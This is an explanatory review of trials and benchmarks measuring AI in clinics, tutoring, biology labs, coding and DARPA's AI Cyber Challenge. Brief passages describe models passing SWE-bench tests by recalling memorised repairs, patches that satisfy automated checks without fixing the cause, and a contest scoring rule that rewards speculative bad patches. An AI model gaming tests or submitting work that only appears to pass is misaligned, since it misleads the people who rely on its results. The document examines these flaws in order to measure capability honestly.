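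In these simulated cases, the system starts with a little information about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis, according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*. This is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question that supplies all the facts at once.

The rules probably lowered the doctors' score, because the doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues. They also could not refer cases to specialists, even though these were some of the hardest diagnostic puzzles in medicine. The size of the system's lead is therefore a poor guide to how it would compare with doctors on everyday cases.

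A simulated case leaves out the steps where the British participants went wrong. The system gets its answers from a written case, not from a frightened patient who might forget to mention that the headache was sudden. The test also ends with the diagnosis, before anyone has to understand, believe or act on it. Microsoft's 85% therefore corresponds to the 94.9% that models achieved alone in the British study. It is good evidence that the system can reason its way to a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how patients would fare if a clinic used the system.

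### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and is part of the clinics' electronic record system. It analyses what the clinician enters during a visit, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians do not have to ask it questions, and they can ignore its advice.

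*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Most of its researchers worked for Penda Health or OpenAI. Errors are only a proxy for patient outcomes, but a randomised trial in the same network of clinics followed the patients themselves.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who used the tool for one patient would almost certainly remember its advice when seeing the next.

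The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group than in the control group, but the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The two results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would make the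 tool look worse than it was.

The tool improved the clinicians' notes. Experts who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used it. Some of this improvement may reflect better note-writing rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

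Good advice also went unused, as in the British study. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Even perfect use of the advice might have changed the main outcome only a little. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more convincing outcomes, but they are so rare that detecting a modest effect could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial rules out a large benefit,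 which the earlier error rates could not do. The tool may also have paid for itself, since the model cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower.

### Tutoring trials with opposite results

The Kenyan trial is one result from one network of clinics. In education, several randomised trials appeared within months of each other in 2026, so they can be compared. Their results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

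Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging school trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms used Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. Their students' scores on a test written by an outside organisation rose 0.26 SD more than scores in the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

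Google and Fab AI equate this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, a figure that is possible only because students in poorer countries typically gain so little in a year. Stronger students benefited more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Some students missed a test, and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students in the group with matched results, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

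*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these students spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, an educational website. They could also open an AI tutor called Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as earlier research would predict for the same website without AI.

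Low use of the tutor may explain this result. Nearly every student tried it, but usage records show that the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan prefers to use 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This figure is fair for students who stay in the programme, but it combines the effect of the AI tutor with that of the practice.

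The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large public university in the United States. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Activity on the course website also fell by 0.90 SD. Some of that drop could be harmless if students asked the tutor their questions instead, but the lower grades suggest that they also missed something useful.

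AI can also help university students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59.

| Trial | How students used the AI | Measure of learning | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, during lessons planned by their teacher | Independent mathematics test | +0.26 |
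| Tennessee | As optional help during remedial practice | School district's mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| One US university | Through a tutor added to the course | Final grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Through tools their instructors designed | Mostly supervised exams on paper | +0.32 |

Chance could explain the difference between the two school trials, because the interval for Sierra Leone includes the Tennessee result. Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.63 SD gap between Sierra Leone and the single US university.

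The trials differ in too many ways to identify one cause. But in both trials with large gains, teachers had built the AI into their teaching, whereas in Tennessee students had to choose to ask for help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, also found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of a set practice routine, though the gains were only marginally significant. The two sets of university results may differ partly because the studies measured learning differently. Final grades can include coursework and participation, while a supervised exam shows what students can do without AI.

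*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI models by how much students learn from them. It randomly assigned students from all subjects to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Using real students avoids the weakness of simulated users. But everyone assigned to a tutor has a tutoring session, so the comparison cannot show how many students would bother to open the tutor in an ordinary school week, which was the main problem in Tennessee.

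A head teacher could not safely predict the effect of an AI tutor from any one of these trials, and a local trial would be too small to help much. If a school with 12 classes copied the Sierra Leone design, and its classes varied as much, the confidence interval would extend about 0.46 SD on either side of the estimate. Usage records would be more informative at first because they can show within weeks that students are ignoring the tutor, although heavy use would not prove that students were learning.

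### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills they might misuse. Much of the evidence comes from written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments, on which leading models outperform experts. These tests do not require a novice to carry out the work by hand.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, chosen partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. Participants worked alone on a series of standard tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

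Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with the models and 12% without. Trials of AI coding tools have produced similar surprises.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

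The result is therefore less reassuring than "no significant difference" might suggest. The mid-2025 models clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, although someone might have expected them to, given their scores on written tests. But assessing the danger requires knowing how large the effect could be, and this trial cannot rule out a doubling. It also cannot show what today's much stronger models would do.

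During the eight weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

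## Coding agents: SWE-bench, maintainers' reviews and timed trials

Programming should be easier to test than medicine or tutoring, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI coding agents (systems that read, edit and run code on their own), relies on such checks. But maintainers, the programmers in charge of real projects, would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed these checks. In early 2025, a randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. When the researchers repeated the trial, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

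### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep it on the website GitHub. Users report a bug or ask for a new feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and check the result. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept the pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

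One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. A test might try such a username, which the repaired code should refuse. Tests that passed before must still pass, in case the repair broke something else. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

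### Why SWE-bench Verified wore out

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of them. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the remaining failures.

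At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the 138, the tests covered things the issue did not ask for. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and written tests for all of them.

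There are 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the ceiling.

Models could get past a flawed test if they had memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not mention, but the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair for the username task when given only the task's ID.

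OpenAI had a conflict of interest, since its rival Anthropic had led this benchmark for most of its history. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples, and OpenAI criticized the replacement it had recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, just as severely. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

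In both benchmarks, the problem comes from the source material. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. They have no reason to make those tests accept every other valid solution.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how maintainers judge solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had once merged, and they did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

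They accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches on which reviewers differ. METR therefore treated 68% as the equivalent of a perfect score:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Benchmark scores need no such adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

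The acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before the adjustment. After it, the gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, though they may have recognised some of the human patches. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

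Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated parts of the software. They rejected others for not properly solving the problem, even though these patches had passed tests written to check that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more rejected for this last reason. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

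The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and maintainers would merge a failed patch for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and flawed tests are likely to be common among such tasks. METR's study included much weaker models, which also fail many fair tasks.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. When METR counted only models that led the field when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than benchmark scores.

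The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that their projects normally run on each change, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

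### Turning the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark meant to test whether maintainers would merge a solution. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what a solution must do before they would merge it. A solution that misses any of these requirements, called blockers, scores zero. If it meets them all, its score also depends on lesser matters such as readability.

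Several of the checks address known faults of SWE-bench. An AI model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct function with an unexpected name can pass. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the unrepaired code cannot detect the bug. Other checks penalise changes to files the agent did not need to touch, and an AI model judges the style.

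One task asks for a function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Using the function for the whole warning was a mandatory requirement, or "blocker", so this solution scored zero.

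Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, so if an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. On the previous version, Grok 4.7 was only seven points behind Claude Opus 5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

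That figure is a minimum for the share of solutions that were fit to merge. A solution can clear every blocker and still score less than 100%, so the share that cleared them all is probably higher than 49.1%.

No maintainer reads the solutions, so the list of requirements is a proxy for what a maintainer would decide. The proxy may be imperfect, given that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, the agent works alone on a single issue, so the score doesn't measure how much time a programmer would save by working with the agent.

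### A coin flip for every task

METR measured time directly in a trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

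Randomly assigning tasks instead of people suits a small trial, because every programmer works both with and without AI and differences in skill largely cancel out. The programmers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so Becker and colleagues could compare the time that similar work took. Counting lines of code or pull requests could have been misleading, because programmers using AI might write longer code or split a job into more pull requests without getting more done.

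The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the programmers' own forecasts suggest that the AI group had, by chance, received slightly harder tasks. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

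The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the programmers believed AI had saved them 20%. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, they would have guessed 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119. The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement, because the interval only just excludes zero. Even at the interval's lower end, the programmers were 22 points too optimistic.

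Screen recordings showed that when programmers used AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues note that people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might well have saved time.

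When AI was allowed, developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. A manager who measured productivity by lines of code would have concluded that AI helped a great deal.

### How the control group disappeared

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR distrusts both estimates.

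By then, many programmers relied on agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some refused to do half their work without them. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

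| What programmers did | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Refused to take part because they might have to work without AI | Too small, because the people who expect to save the most are missing |
| Withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small, because the tasks with the largest savings are missing |
| Left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI | Probably too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
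| Ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy | Unclear: too small if they counted the waiting, too large if they forgot time spent checking |
| Produced work of different quality with AI | Unclear: too small if the AI version was better, too large if it was worse |

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 10% less time and the other four take half an hour each. All ten take 20 hours by hand and 12.8 hours with AI, a saving of 36%. If the programmer submits only the first six to a trial because they are unwilling to do the other four by hand, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

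Now suppose a better model cuts two more tasks to half an hour, and the programmer withholds those from the trial too. The true saving rises to 49%, but the trial still measures 10%. Eventually nobody will do any task by hand, so the trial will have no comparison group. Hospitals that could not switch off their sepsis alarms for a test had a similar problem.

METR thinks the selection affects a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the people left out include the heaviest users of AI. It believes AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The estimates of 4% and 18% are best treated as rough lower limits.

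### Estimates without a no-AI group

One way around the problem is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight working hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, a common job in AI research. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

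No one had to give up AI or had the option of withholding a task. But the result compares a newer model with an older one, so it does not show how much either helps over working by hand. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, which leaves out the maintainers' concerns about style and upkeep.

Surveys are easier to run than timed trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent believed AI made them about three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had judged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains.

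People's answers about speed and value can differ even if both are correct. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

For example, a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments, which AI does not speed up. Now the researcher spends 38 hours on experiments and two hours making charts with AI. The charts would take 40 hours by hand but are worth only as much as three hours of experiments. The speed-up on the old tasks is 1, and the value of the week's work has risen from 40 to 41 hours of experiments, a factor of about 1.03. But this week's work would take 78 hours by hand, so the speed-up on the new tasks is 1.95. The researcher could honestly report being almost twice as fast while achieving barely more than before.

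### Merged changes as a production metric

The record of merged changes covers ordinary work and does not depend on anyone's memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates and added up each person's hours for each day.

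| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | Worth 12 hours or more by hand | Worth 24 hours or more by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, the last column is good evidence that AI was helping. The first quarter's 2.0% represents only two days, but the rise since late 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

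The estimates are the weak point, since the highest of the three for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a day's output estimated at 24 hours of work would really take 12, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. As with the researcher's charts, some changes may not be worth the days they would take by hand.

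Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic formula to estimate the effect on research output. If coding took a share β of researchers' time, and their other work has not sped up, multiplying the amount of code by M multiplies their output by M^β. If coding took half their time, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

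The formula treats every line as equally useful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.8 reduces the estimated gain from 2.8 to about 2.1, and adjusting for code that nobody needed would reduce it further. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Only the company has the data that could settle such questions, and it may not want to share them. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions about risk but cannot fully check them.

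Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times to compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that had not. This provides a control group without asking anyone to give up AI, but early adopters may differ from other firms, and the comparison will be impossible once every firm has adopted.

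Chen and Stratton found that both AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that the firms' software output did not rise proportionally. With agents, code review slowed output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Such a firm would probably gain more from an agent whose code needs less correction than from one that writes code faster.

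## A live competition: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful test partly because AI models had already seen its tasks. The US defence agency DARPA avoided this problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair security flaws the organisers had kept secret. The results are good evidence that such systems can do this work without human help. The ranking is harder to interpret, because several capable systems broke down during the final.

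### From 42 teams to one final

The contest ran from 2023 to 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes. Entrants' systems combined language models with older techniques, mainly fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. The systems worked on real open-source software, such as the file transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted flaws.

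A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. It lasted one day and covered five programs, with budgets hundreds of times smaller than in the final, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug.

The final began on 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Over about 143 hours, the systems received 53 challenges, 48 of which counted towards the score. Some challenges required a system to search a whole program, and others only a recent change to the code. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole program and six for a change, with up to eight challenges running at once.

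### How the points worked

The fullest analysis of the contest is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The writers include members of three finalist teams, including the winner, and staff of the company that ran the contest. They explain that the organisers weighted each kind of submission by how much of a programmer's time it would save or waste.

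| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw, meaning an input that makes the program crash | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the submissions that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three kinds earned full points if submitted immediately and half if submitted at the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through was worth about 4.5 points.

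For each challenge, the organisers also multiplied a team's total by a factor that depended on its accuracy. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% of its points if half were, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

This is lenient towards guessing. Suppose a system has four correct submissions worth 16 points in total, then submits six speculative patches, one of which is right and earns four points. Half of its ten submissions are now correct, so it scores 20 × 0.94, or nearly 19 points. The six guesses have gained it almost three points, even though five were bad patches that a real maintainer would have had to read and reject.

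### What the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, entrants had found 37% and patched 25%.

The technology clearly improved during that year, but the two rounds were not equally hard. Teams had larger budgets and rehearsals for the final, which also left out the Linux kernel, where only one team had found a flaw in the semifinal. The 86% also combines the teams' results. The best single system, Team Atlanta's, found 43 flaws, at most 68% of those planted.

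The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the winners in August 2025, with patches for 11. The count later rose as people checked the systems' output. Zhang and colleagues report 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues.

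DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or linked report and gives total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones, so DARPA's average probably includes many duplicates. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

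The cost per distinct flaw is more useful to a buyer. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $2,400 for each flaw it found. Theori, which came third, spent $31,800 to find 34 flaws, or about $940 each. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of development.

### What the live format fixed

To prevent contamination, the organisers wrote most of the flaws for the contest and did not reveal which software they would use. They also supplied the cloud accounts, sent out the challenges and judged the submissions. All seven systems therefore faced the same problems at the same time with the same budget, and no team could rerun a bad result.

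The judging was stricter than SWE-bench's automated tests. The organisers tested each patch against the crash-causing inputs that all the teams had found for that flaw, and then reviewed it by hand. Zhang and colleagues later showed why the manual review was needed. They gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its patches passed the automated checks for 53 flaws, but experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

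A team's own tests could also overstate how well its system would perform. *PatchIsland*, a 2026 paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that it repaired 84 of 92 flaws (91%) in internal tests but 31 of 43 (72%) in the final. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Time pressure may explain part of it. One of the team's patching agents could repair a Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but in the final, compiling Wireshark took most of the 30 minutes the system allowed.

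Although the teams had equal budgets, their other resources differed, so the ranking reflects their organisations as well as their methods. Team Atlanta's technical report has 46 authors, whereas 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 people working full-time. Teams could also pay for language-model use beyond the free development credits.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planting flaws lets organisers calculate what share a system finds, which is impossible with natural flaws because nobody knows how many there are. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or differ from them in other ways.

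In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the organisers added invented communication protocols to curl and put much the same simple mistake in the code for three of them. He thought the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them. He later heard that the general idea had been to put back flaws that a project's programmers had once made and since fixed. That would have been more natural, and he did not know why the organisers had not done it for curl. Reusing old flaws exactly would have risked contamination, since their fixes are public.

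Stenberg looked closely only at curl, but Zhang and colleagues' tests on the whole set support a similar conclusion. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. However, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

Real flaws seem to have been harder to repair than planted ones. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found (43 of 54) but 48% of the real ones (12 of 25). The real flaws came from only ten projects, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

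The contest also left out some kinds of flaw. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted only if it could make the program crash when run through one of the supplied test programs. For example, a website that shows one customer another customer's bills has a serious flaw but may never crash.

### Systems built to the scoring rule

A scoring rule had distorted an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, which awarded points for keeping software available as well as for security. Team Atlanta, some of whose members took part, recalls that systems that put availability before fixing bugs tended to score higher.

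The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded something closer to what DARPA wanted. A patch could earn three times as many points as a proof, and Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* cites this difference as the reason a strong patching system was crucial to winning. A programmer would presumably also prefer a fix to a report of the problem alone.

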